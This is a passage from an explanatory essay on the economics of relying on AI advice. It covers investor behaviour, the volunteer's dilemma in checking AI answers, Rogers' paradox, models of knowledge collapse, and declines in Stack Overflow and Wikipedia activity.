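Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, reports more of the results in *Your Portfolio on AI*. Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. A temporary product change also helps rule out the possibility that people who adopt AI were about to buy funds anyway. In December 2025 the platform changed the AI's standing instructions to encourage specific recommendations, and in January it changed them back. The share of answers naming something to buy rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%, while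 the share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by the same amount.

The gains depended on good advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people chose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every way. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The advice was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as coming from a bank with a disclosed interest.

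The advice people get also depends on what they ask for. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models picked undiversified portfolios, chose companies mainly based on media attention, and earned no statistically significant abnormal returns. Someone who asks an AI which shares to buy may therefore end up holding whatever is in the news, rather than the index fund they might have held if they had asked how to invest.

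The 1980 model can explain why Baldinger's investors did better when they gave up some of their own judgment. Buying an index fund means accepting the market's prices, which is worth doing because other people still pay to investigate companies. If the investors' earlier stock picking contained little real evidence, it was mostly noise. In the example above, halving the standard deviation of the noise would cut the share of informed traders from 29% to 15% without making prices less informative, since ρ² would stay the same.

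Gupta still worries about what happens as more people follow the same advice. A single Vanguard fund that holds nearly the whole US stock market received 54% of the AI's recommendations. Such a fund spreads money across thousands of companies, so an error about any one of them hardly matters, but everyone who followed the advice would share an error about how much to hold in US shares. Baldinger's results measure the benefit to the investors, not the effect on prices.

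### When dissent cannot be traded

Dissenters can profit in a market because they can trade at prices set by the people they disagree with. In the 1980 Grossman–Stiglitz model, informed traders can earn money from their research only by trading before the price reveals what they know.

A doctor has no such opportunity. Suppose she discovers that the sepsis program from the earlier example misses patients who take a certain drug. She can treat her own patients better, but her gain doesn't depend on how many other hospitals make the mistake, whereas an investor's potential gain grows with the amount of money on the wrong side of the trade. The doctor also couldn't bet against Epic, the company that sells the program, because it is privately owned.

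Call dissent *tradable* if the person who disagrees can take a position that pays more when more people are wrong. By that test, some settings outside finance have a reward like the one in the model, though it is often weaker:

| Setting | What a lone dissenter can do | Does the reward grow as others follow the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, commodities, prediction markets | Bet against the price | Yes |
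| Insurance and lending | Offer better terms to customers whom the shared model rates as too risky | Yes, until competitors notice |
| Hiring | Hire good applicants whom other firms' software rejects | Partly |
| Medicine | Treat their own patients better | Usually not |
| Public policy | Publish an argument or advise differently | Usually not |

The paradox applies only partly to hiring. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, every firm turned away some of the same applicants. A firm that looked at them again might find good employees whom nobody else was trying to hire, and it would have a better choice of applicants as more firms used similar models. But nobody can bet against an applicant whom the software overrates, so no market corrects such errors. The hiring manager who does the extra work also may not share in the firm's gain.

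Lenders and insurers have a more direct reward, but it can take years to arrive. A lender that accepts customers the common model rejects learns whether it was right only after they repay or default. For many policy questions, nobody ever finds out who was right, because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

One remedy would be to create a market where none exists, for example by letting people bet on whether the sepsis program misses a particular group of patients. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* finds that more kinds of market combine what traders know when information costs less, so AI that lowers c would help. But Grossman and Stiglitz point out that new markets give traders more prices to learn from, which removes the noise that lets informed people earn a return. They also show that trade disappears as the share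 of informed traders approaches zero or one, because everyone then believes nearly the same thing. Few people would have a reason to bet on one hospital program other than knowing the answer, so a doctor with good evidence might find nobody to bet with.

### Coexistence without a market

Independent work can survive without trading if people value its results for their own use. Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, makes this argument by analogy with the 1980 paper. He asks whether AI will replace content creators, including journalists and academic researchers. Each person in his model can create something new at cost C and get a benefit R from using it, or use AI at a lower cost c. The benefit of AI, r(λ), rises with the share λ of people who still create, because the AI learns from their work. The AI is worthless if nobody creates and almost as good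 as a human creator if everyone does.

Neither extreme can last. If everyone used AI, it would have nothing to learn from, and anyone could do better by creating. If everyone created, anyone could get nearly the same benefit for less by using AI. People therefore switch until both choices pay the same:

R − C = r(λ) − c.

Suppose, as an invented example, that R = 10, C = 4, c = 1 and r(λ) = 10λ. Creating yields 6, and using AI also yields 6 when λ = 0.7, so 70% of people create. If AI becomes free, the share falls to 60%. (Li writes that fewer people create as the AI's cost rises, but his equation implies the reverse.) If the AI also needs less human work to be useful, the share falls further.

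Li concludes that AI will not replace human creators completely, but in the model the two can coexist without AI bringing lasting benefit to anyone. In this example, everyone ends up with a payoff of 6, the same as if AI had never existed. The equation makes the payoffs with and without AI equal for any numbers, because people keep moving to AI until it is stale enough to cancel out its lower cost.

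The result also depends on people noticing that the AI has become worse. A stale model may give answers as fluent as before, and its users would then have no reason to return to independent work. Li assumes that AI learns only from what people create, and he says his conclusion may change if AI can learn directly from the physical world, for example through sensors. An AI that gathers its own observations could stay useful with few human contributors, though if everyone used it, they would still share its errors.

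Li's creators also differ from informed traders in that they get R − C however many other people create, while a trader's reward rises when fewer others are informed. Creators use their own work, unlike the news producers whom Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet have since modeled. When deciding whether to create, they don't consider what their work would add to the AI that everyone else uses.

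## Who checks when everyone can use someone else's check?

A published check of AI advice is a *public good*: any number of people can use it, and nobody can easily charge them for it. An investor who finds a shared error can profit by trading on it, but someone who finds a mistake in an AI's tax advice and posts the correction usually earns nothing from the people who read it.

Suppose 1,000 business owners ask the same AI model the same tax question and all get the same answer. As in the earlier example, a mistake costs each owner $5,000, and an accountant who charges $100 fixes 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth $40 to each owner and $40,000 to all of them together. Ten cents from each would cover the fee. But no owner will spend $100 to gain $40, and an owner who doesn't contribute can still read the result, so nobody pays for the check.

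If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth $400 to each owner. Each would pay the $100 if they were sure nobody else would, but would rather someone else paid.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzed games of this kind, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the payoffs. Everyone gets b if at least one person volunteers and nothing otherwise, and each volunteer pays c. Here b is $400 and c is $100.

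The best outcome is for exactly one owner to pay, and it would be stable if the owners could reach it. The one who pays would lose by stopping, and the others would lose by paying as well. But there are 1,000 such outcomes, one for each owner, and strangers who can't talk to each other have no way to pick one. If all N owners behave alike, each pays with some probability p, which has to make paying and waiting equally good:

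b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)).

The left side is what an owner gets by paying, and the right side is the average payoff from waiting for somebody else. Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. So for any one owner, the chance that none of the others pays is c/b, or 25%, however many others there are. Nobody pays only if this owner holds back too, and the chance of that is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Owners | Chance that each one pays | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
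|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 25% |

Adding users makes the failure more likely, even though it also makes the check more valuable to the group. Each owner ends up with $300 on average, the same as they would get by buying their own check. If one owner were certain to pay, the other 999 would get $400 each.

The calculation assumes that one check is as good as many, that whoever checks publishes the result for free, and that the others believe it. If a second accountant would catch some of the mistakes the first one missed, the group needs more checks than the 1.4 it gets. If the owners don't believe each other's results, each has to buy a check, so they can't free-ride but also lose the benefit of sharing.

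Owners in this game also choose at the same moment, but people tend to wait for others to act when they can. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three people two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, two-thirds of them at the last moment. Users of AI advice have no common deadline, and those who wait for a correction may act on the wrong answer in the meantime.

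Differences between users can help. If, at the 1% error rate, one owner is a former accountant who can do the check with $20 worth of her time, she will do it because it is worth $40 to her, and everybody benefits. Adding a second former accountant makes it less certain that anyone will check, because each can now hope that the other will. If the two behave alike, there is a 25% chance that neither checks. With fifty former accountants, the chance that nobody checks is 49%.

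### Volunteers in experiments

In experiments, large groups find volunteers more reliably than this theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In the two groups of about 100 people, the theory predicts that fewer than 1% will volunteer, but 21% did at the lower cost and 18% at the higher one. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of three-person groups at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. In the largest groups, about twenty people paid when one would have been enough, but the groups still earned 86–90% of the maximum possible total. Three-person groups earned 61% at the lower cost and 34% at the higher one.

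*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that each person volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer. The paper explains this with a model in which people's choices are partly random. In a large group, even a little randomness makes it likely that someone volunteers. If each of 1,000 users has a 1 in 200 chance of checking for reasons unrelated to what the others do, the chance that nobody checks is 0.7%.

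Some of that apparent randomness comes from people who like doing the job. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) let people give up $1 or $4 to help an unlucky member of their group. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who prefers to be the one who helps. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the researchers announced who had paid. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that such people explain how Wikipedia and Linux get written, and that they are enough to overcome free-riding unless the job needs a great many volunteers. Dislike of unknown odds could have a similar effect. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) presents a model in which this dislike leads some members of large groups to volunteer every time, so the group always gets its benefit.

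*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people in an ordinary online labor market to rate online comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer to rate another batch. If at least one team member agreed, everyone on the team got €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so in the largest teams some 150 people volunteered when one was enough. Of those working alone with no bonus, 27% still agreed. This matters for the owners facing a 1% error rate, who would also spend more on a check than they would personally gain from it. When the researchers told another set of workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the pay, team size did make a difference.

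These results are good reason to doubt the 25% figure. But the volunteers all knew that somebody had to do a job, and roughly what it was worth. A user who reads a fluent answer from an AI may not realize there is anything to check, and an unchecked answer looks the same as a checked one. The volunteers were also asked for only one or a few small favors, while AI models produce new answers all day.

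### Rogers' paradox

A check can also go out of date. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied this problem in an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps find out at a cost which behavior currently works, and others copy a member of the previous generation. The argument has three steps:

1. Learning for oneself pays the same however many others do it.
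2. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has learned recently, so copiers get almost the same information without paying for it and do better than learners.
3. When nearly everyone copies, hardly anyone is watching the environment. The information gets passed along until it is out of date, and copiers do worse than learners.

At some intermediate share of copiers, copiers and learners do equally well, and natural selection carries the population to that point. But neither does better there than learners do in a population without copiers. Copying is easier than learning, yet its spread has left the population no better off on average, which is *Rogers' paradox*.

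The mathematics is short. Let B be the value of the right behavior, k the share of it that learning costs, u the chance of a change in each generation, and q the share of copiers. A learner gets B(1 − k). A copier's information goes back to somebody who learned it t generations ago with probability q^(t−1)(1 − q), and it has survived every change since with probability (1 − u)^t. Rogers assumes that after a change the old behavior is as likely to do harm as good, so on average it is worth nothing. Adding up over all t, a copier gets

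B(1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − q(1 − u)).

Suppose knowing the right way to file is worth $400 a year, finding out costs $100, and the rules have a 10% chance of changing each year. Then two-thirds of people copy, and everyone nets $300 on average. Compared with everyone finding out for themselves, the average filing method is worth $333 instead of $400, but average spending on learning falls from $100 to $33.

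Making copying easier doesn't help. If copying used up a tenth of the benefit, 44% of people would copy, and everyone would still get $300. If the cost of learning fell to $50, however, only 22% would copy and everyone would get $350. So, as in the market model, AI that makes answers easier to copy has a different effect from AI that makes evidence easier to gather.

The paradox depends on the environment changing. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model in code, copiers take over almost completely when the environment never changes, and everyone is then better off.

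The best-known way out is to copy first and learn for oneself only when the result disappoints. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, find that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure learning. Once it is common, neither of the other two tends to replace it, unless copying is very inaccurate or requires far more resources than learning, or the environment changes very fast. In the filing example, last year's method would be wrong in about 5% of years. If people could spot the error before it did any harm, they would pay $100 only in those years and average $395.

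### An AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to the model and simulates 1,000 people in a world where the right behavior has a 1% chance of changing at each step. A person who tries to learn alone succeeds about 63% of the time. People can ask the AI without penalty, and after each step it takes on the average of what they know. In the long run, about 58% of people have the right behavior, the same as in a population without AI. That figure is slightly below 63% because of how the simulation replaces people who die. The drawback of learning in this version is a lower chance of success, so equal payoffs also mean equal accuracy.

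The researchers then tried several changes:

| Change | Effect on the share of people who are right |
|---|---|
| Block the AI whenever learning alone has better odds | None, though people use the AI much less |
| Let people try the AI's answer, then learn alone if it fails | Rises, but by less when the world changes fast |
| Update the AI rarely | Falls, especially when the world changes fast |
| Let the AI gather its own evidence cheaply and reliably | Rises substantially |
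| Let the AI gather its own evidence cheaply but badly | Falls, unless people check its answers |
| Make people 10% worse at learning alone each time they use the AI | Falls below the level for people who check and keep their skills |
| The same, but let people learn from other people at a higher cost | Stays high, as people move away from the AI |

Blocking an AI that is worse than one's own research changes little, because people in the model already go back to learning alone when the AI falls behind. Trying the AI's answer first works better because it gives people two chances to be right. If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person working alone 63%, someone who can use both is right about 84% of the time.

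Collins and colleagues assume that people can tell whether the AI's answer worked. A programmer often can, because bad code crashes. The doctors in the sepsis example usually couldn't tell, and most people in the film-trivia experiments didn't. The escape from the paradox therefore works for errors that are easy to notice, which are also the ones most likely to be found without it.

An AI that knows only what its average user knows is also unlike current models, which know far more about most subjects. The simulation that lets the AI gather its own evidence may be closer to models that search the web or test code by running it. In that simulation, the population does better even if people accept every answer, provided the AI is usually right about what it finds.

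### Is less checking a loss?

If 1,000 owners each pay an accountant $100 to answer the same question, they spend $100,000 on an answer they could have bought once for $100 and shared. Most of those checks are waste, so a large fall in checking could save a lot of money.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the money owners save on checks by sharing results equals the extra money they lose to mistakes. At a 10% error rate, owners who all buy their own check file a wrong return 2% of the time. Each owner loses an expected $100 to mistakes and pays a $100 fee for the check. When owners share results and hope for a volunteer, they file a wrong return 4% of the time. Each then loses an expected $200 to mistakes and spends an average of only 14 cents on checking. The total is $200 either way, so counting only checks, or only mistakes, would make sharing look harmful.

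Sharing does better when people's costs differ, as in the model in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026). A sender, such as a firm, releases information to persuade an audience. Each member can pay to learn the truth, and the finding may then reach everyone else. Suppose two people have equally much at stake and each would check 80% of the time if they couldn't share. With full sharing, each checks only 44% of the time, and each person's chance of learning the truth falls from 80% to 69%. But their total losses from mistakes and fees fall by 28%.

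Sharing checks takes nothing away from either person, because both can still check with the same effort as before. It makes skipping a check less risky, which helps people for whom checking takes a lot of effort. In the volunteer's dilemma, checking takes everyone the same effort, and people check less until that benefit is gone.

The drop from 80% to 69% occurs when the sender's information is held fixed. Lukyanov and Safaryan also prove that knowledge can fall when the sender is free to respond, but under their formulas that fall is less than 0.4 percentage points.

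Cheaper checks can do more damage than wider sharing does. In another part of the model, a fall in the cost of checking leads the sender to stop releasing information. People then check more often but know less, and they are worse off even after counting what they save on fees. Similarly, an AI developer might publish less of its own testing because it expects customers to test the product themselves.

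In this model, if every finding has a fixed chance of reaching everyone, a growing audience comes close to knowing the truth at almost no cost. The 1,000 owners fail a quarter of the time because, unlike some people in the model, none of them can check for almost nothing. In a very large group with varied costs, the chance that nobody checks approaches the lowest cost anyone faces, divided by b. If many owners could check for $20 and none for less, that chance would be about 5% at the 10% error rate.

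### When checkers persist and when they disappear

With identical owners who care only about money, the outcome depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| AI's error rate | Value of a check to each owner | Chance that nobody checks | Wrong returns | Wrong returns if one check were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 | 25% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | $200 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | $120 | 83% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
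| 1% | $40 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Better AI still means fewer mistakes, but it also leads fewer people to check for the ones that remain. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the share of wrong returns falls only from 4.0% to 2.6%.

Some people will keep checking if a check is worth its cost to them even when nobody else reads it. They may have unusual expertise, enjoy finding mistakes, or have more at stake than others. A tax firm that files for three of the owners and covers their losses would gain $120 from a check at the 1% error rate, so it would pay the $100. Hospital chains and large employers are in a similar position. The more of an AI's users one organization is responsible for, the less free-riding matters.

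Too few people check in two situations. In the first, many people could each benefit from a check but can leave it to someone else. In the second, copiers have replaced learners until both groups do equally well. Assigning one person to check would fix the first problem with a single check. Keeping up with a changing world requires repeated checks, or users who notice when an answer has stopped working.

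Users stop checking the AI's advice when it is right so often that no single user gains from checking, nobody does it for its own sake, and the remaining errors are hard to see. A single owner stops paying $100 for a check when the AI's error rate falls to 2.5%, but for the 1,000 owners as a group, a check stays worth $100 until the error rate falls to 0.0025%.

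## Can shared knowledge run down while individual decisions improve?

In Rogers' model, too much copying corrects itself, because copied information goes stale and learning for oneself becomes worthwhile again. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a situation without that correction, in which people gain less from learning when their community knows less. Shared knowledge can therefore keep declining even after AI advice has improved people's current decisions.

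### What people learn for themselves and what they add for others

A programmer who tracks down a rare bug learns what was wrong with her program and something about how the database behind it works. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first *context-specific* knowledge and the second *general* knowledge. Her employer pays her to fix the program, but she gets little for writing up what she learned about the database, even though many other programmers would benefit.

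The model makes five assumptions:

1. A good decision takes both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a patient without understanding the disease.
2. The same effort produces both kinds: a private signal about one's own case and a small public signal that adds to what everyone knows.
3. General knowledge makes effort more rewarding, because a doctor who understands the disease can make use of what an examination reveals.
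4. AI advice about one's own case makes effort less rewarding, because it supplies much of what the effort would have revealed.
5. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, treatments and software appear, so people have to keep renewing it.

Nobody in the model learns for the sake of the public signal, because each person's contribution is a negligible part of the total.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of people's errors about it), and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own case. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both errors are smaller than one unit, which happens with probability G(X) × G(Y). Here G is the chance that a normally distributed error of the given precision is that small. A person who makes an effort e, at a cost of e^α/α, has

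Y = p + k·e + A,

where p is what they knew already, k is how much effort teaches them, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. The next generation inherits a stock X′ given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + N·e) + D.

N is larger when more people pool what they learn, and D measures how fast the world changes.

The table shows where the stock settles for invented values (α = 1.2, p = 0.5, k = 4, N = 100, D = 0.25), if the community starts with plenty of general knowledge. The last column subtracts the cost of effort from the share of decisions that succeed.

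| AI advice alone is right about one's own case | People are right about the general question | People are right about their own case | Decisions that succeed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (a guess is right 52% of the time) | 93% | 74% | 69% | 0.58 |
| 69% | 92% | 76% | 70% | 0.65 |
| 76% | 89% | 78% | 70% | 0.68 |
| 79% | 84% | 80% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 82% | 68% | 83% | 56% | 0.56 |
| 85% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0 |

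At first, better advice mostly saves people effort. Beyond about 76%, it adds little to what they know about their own cases but substantially reduces their general knowledge, and they end up worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on p, that net benefit has at most one peak as advice improves and that it always falls eventually.

The harm takes time to appear. If a community that has never had AI starts using the 85% advice, the first generation still has its inherited knowledge, and its success rate is 80% instead of 69%. The rate falls to 72% in the next generation and 66% in the one after that. The decline then slows but never stops. A trial that measured only the first generation would find a large benefit.

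### When knowledge collapses

In the collapsed state, nobody has general knowledge, and nobody tries to learn because learning about one's own case is useless without general knowledge. Whether a community near that state collapses depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for it. This responsiveness, the *elasticity* of effort, is 1/(α − 1) in the model, so with α = 1.2, a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 5%.

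A trap exists if, when X is close to zero, people make less effort than is needed to keep the stock steady. The stock loses about D·X² per period as the world changes, so the effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to G(X), which near zero is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people make is proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). If that exponent is greater than 2, effort falls faster than the amount needed as X shrinks, and a small stock drains away. This happens when α − 1 is below 1/4, or equivalently when the elasticity is above 4.

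Even then, a community with enough general knowledge can keep it, provided the AI isn't too accurate. In the example, when advice is 76% accurate, the community's knowledge recovers as long as people start out right about the general question more than about 4% of the time. When advice is 82% accurate, they have to start out right more than about 30% of the time. Once advice is more than about 83% accurate, general knowledge runs down from any starting level. Just below that threshold, people are still right about the general question half of the time, so a small further improvement in the AI causes a large loss of general knowledge.

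If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, and any positive stock grows back to a single stable level. That level still falls as advice improves, and it approaches zero as advice becomes perfect.

### Which assumptions the collapse depends on

Nobody has measured the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists this among five criticisms of the model, and also points to a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies. An elasticity above 4 is high compared with the value of 1 implied by the quadratic cost of effort (α = 2) that economists often assume.

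The trap also depends on context-specific knowledge being worthless without general knowledge. If it had even a little value alone, people would make some effort at X = 0, which would produce some general knowledge, and the stock would start to recover, though it could still settle at a low level. The sharp division between the two kinds of knowledge is also doubtful. An AI that recommends a drug uses medical knowledge as well as facts about the patient, whereas the AI in the model supplies only facts about the patient.

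In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already wrong in fields where a computer can check the answers, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite AI systems that have proved theorems and found faster ways to multiply matrices. In one extension, they let AI contribute *synthetic data*, new information that it generates without human effort. General knowledge can then no longer stay at zero, although better AI advice still lowers it.

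The contribution doesn't have to be large. In the example, people without AI add about 18.7 units of precision per period. If the 85% AI itself adds 0.5 units, less than 3% of that, people end up right about the general question 76% of the time, and 65% of their decisions succeed. That is fewer than without AI, but they save enough effort that their net benefit is 0.65 instead of 0.58. If the AI adds only 0.05 units, fewer than half of their decisions succeed and they are worse off.

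People in the model are also identical and live for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out everyone who produces general knowledge for reasons other than solving their own problems. Robbins compares them to women past childbearing age, who, according to anthropological work by Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, make up roughly a third of adult women in every population studied and use their experience to help younger relatives. Senior doctors who write guidelines and engineers who maintain documentation play a similar part. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to work, because they were never doing it to solve a case of their own.

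Robbins notes that such people enter the equations in the same way as synthetic data, so the collapsed state disappears if there are any of them. By the calculation above, 0.5 units from dedicated experts would be enough to leave everyone better off, but 0.05 would not. The experts would have to keep discovering new things, because preserved knowledge still goes out of date. They would also need successors, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the passing of know-how from experts to novices.

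Collapse remains possible in two further extensions, but under different conditions. In the first, AI may help people pool their knowledge as well as advise them, but the stock still shrinks toward zero unless pooling improves fast enough as advice gets better. In the second, people may be able to learn about their own case with less effect on general knowledge. If the public signal is proportional to e^β instead of e, the trap requires α − 1 to be below β/4. A β below 1 makes collapse less likely, because even a little effort then adds a useful amount to the stock.

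### Worse advice or better pooling

Because too much accuracy causes the damage, one remedy is to limit it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that does this by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations. Under the best such policy, the regulator first blocks all advice, if necessary, until people have rebuilt the stock of general knowledge. It then permanently caps the accuracy of the advice at the level that maximizes net benefit.

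In the example, that cap would be close to 76%. If the AI were capable of 85%, the cap would reduce the first generation's success rate from 80% to 74%. The proof that the policy is best is based only on the long-run average, so it gives no weight to people who receive worse medical advice during a ban, however long the ban lasts. Each user would also benefit from evading the cap, since the harm falls on others. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes the remedy as politically infeasible.

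Pooling human knowledge better has no such drawback in the model. It raises the stock of shared knowledge, encourages effort, and always increases net benefit, but it gives limited protection against collapse. The precision of advice that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of how much people pool. In the example, pooling ten times as much raises the advice accuracy at which shared knowledge collapses from about 83% to 89%.

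A single chatbot for everyone may be a poor way to pool knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and passes a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Separate systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsens it on at least one topic.

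### People who produce information for a living

Journalists produce general knowledge to sell, not as a by-product, and they make most of their money from advertisers who pay to reach their readers. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) ask what happens when AI gives readers the news without sending them to the outlet that reported it.

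In the model, AI takes a share λ of the time people spend looking for information, so producers earn money only from the remaining 1 − λ. If all information is truthful, they produce new information at the rate

((1 − λ) × v/c)^(1/(ε − σ)),

where v is its value to readers and c the cost of producing it. The exponent, which is positive, depends on how fast costs rise with output (ε) and how fast readers lose interest as there is more to read (σ). Old information loses its relevance at a constant rate. The ratio v/c is low when society knows very little, because reporters have nothing to build on, and low again when it knows a great deal, because there is little left worth adding.

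A higher λ always reduces the stock of information. With the values in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's charts, doubling λ from 20% to 40% cuts the stock by about 19%. When λ reaches slightly above 50%, the stock can no longer sustain itself and falls to zero. This shows that a gradual loss of readers can end in a sudden collapse, but because the values are only illustrative, it doesn't show how many readers real newspapers can lose before this happens.

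AI also processes and passes on information more efficiently, which could either increase or reduce the amount of new information produced. It makes reporting cheaper, but it also makes being first with a story less valuable, much as an informative share price reduces the reward for gathering information in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Even if producers create less, each reader may find more of what exists.

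Lies make matters worse because they are cheaper to produce than true stories. When true and false stories are equally interesting to people who can't tell them apart, producers publish lies if two fractions add up to less than one: the share of readers who can recognize a lie, and the cost of a lie relative to a true story. If 60% of readers can recognize lies and a lie costs half as much as a true story, nobody publishes lies. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 30% of the cost of a true story, lies make up 59% of new stories (with σ = 0.5, as in the charts).

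In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, published with the paper, Wei Li (2025) notes that the model gives no threshold at which the loss of readers outweighs the gain in efficiency, no realistic estimates of the quantities involved, and no socially best level of λ. The model also describes news better than science, where grants, patents and subscriptions pay for research that few people read. Li adds that news and science could become more alike if AI becomes the usual way to consult research and readers stop going to the original source.

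Stiglitz favors making AI companies pay for what they use. He told Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns…*, that producers otherwise lack the returns that make basic research worthwhile. Some companies already do this, and Gioino mentions OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*. Unlike a cap on accuracy, payment doesn't make advice worse. But it has to reach the people who find things out, and it is hard to see whom to pay for a remark on a public forum.

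### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, was one of the first places where researchers could see people turn to AI instead. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

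Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other sites, this last drop averaged 15% over the six months and reached 25% by the end. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the remaining posts received about as many positive and negative votes as before, so the site wasn't losing only its worst posts.

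The decline has since gone much further. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tracked the number of questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, it was about 80% below the earlier trend. They also had an AI model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

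Advanced questions have become a larger share of a much smaller total. If Python followed the overall trend, then for every 100 questions that would once have appeared, about 20 appear now. Roughly one is basic, down from 33, seven are intermediate, down from 53, and 11 are advanced, down from 15. Advanced questions would then have fallen by about a quarter, and the true fall is probably larger, because widely used languages such as Python lost more questions than most.

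On Wikipedia, the evidence of decline is clearer for reading than for editing. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, took 2,206 popular, recently created articles and had GPT-3.5 write an article under each title. They then compared articles that closely resembled the AI's version with those that didn't, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. In their first six months, the similar articles lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others. They also lost about seven monthly edits, but that estimate is uncertain, and older articles showed no clear effect on edits.

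The relative loss came largely because the dissimilar articles, which served as the comparison group, gained views and edits, while activity on the similar articles hardly changed. An earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the languages it examined. Both studies end too early to show whether editors eventually lose interest when fewer people read their work.

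Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less new knowledge. Another question about how to write a loop adds nothing a programmer couldn't already look up, and most of the missing questions on Stack Overflow seem to be like this. The likely loss of advanced questions is more worrying, but a hard question adds to public knowledge only if somebody answers it, and Han and colleagues counted questions, not answers. Votes don't show whether a post adds new knowledge either, since readers may like a clear answer to an old question as much as a new discovery.

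Programmers may also be solving as many new problems as before without sharing the solutions publicly. If a programmer and an AI model work out a fix in a private chat, other people can't read it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the record belongs to the company that runs the model. The company might train its next model on it, and that model would then give users the fix as advice. But nobody outside the company would see who had found the fix or how, and the next programmer would have no discussion to check the advice against.

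## How can private evidence go unused even when people have it?

People can have evidence, set it aside because the advice looks stronger, and leave no record of it. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient's skin has turned blotchy, but the sepsis program gives the patient a low score and she goes along with it. The chart then shows only the low score and her agreement, so nobody who reads it later will know there was evidence against the score.

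These two failures need different remedies. Paying nurses to examine patients more closely helps if they weren't looking, but it does nothing for their colleagues if the nurses still act on the score and keep what they saw to themselves.

### How a cascade starts

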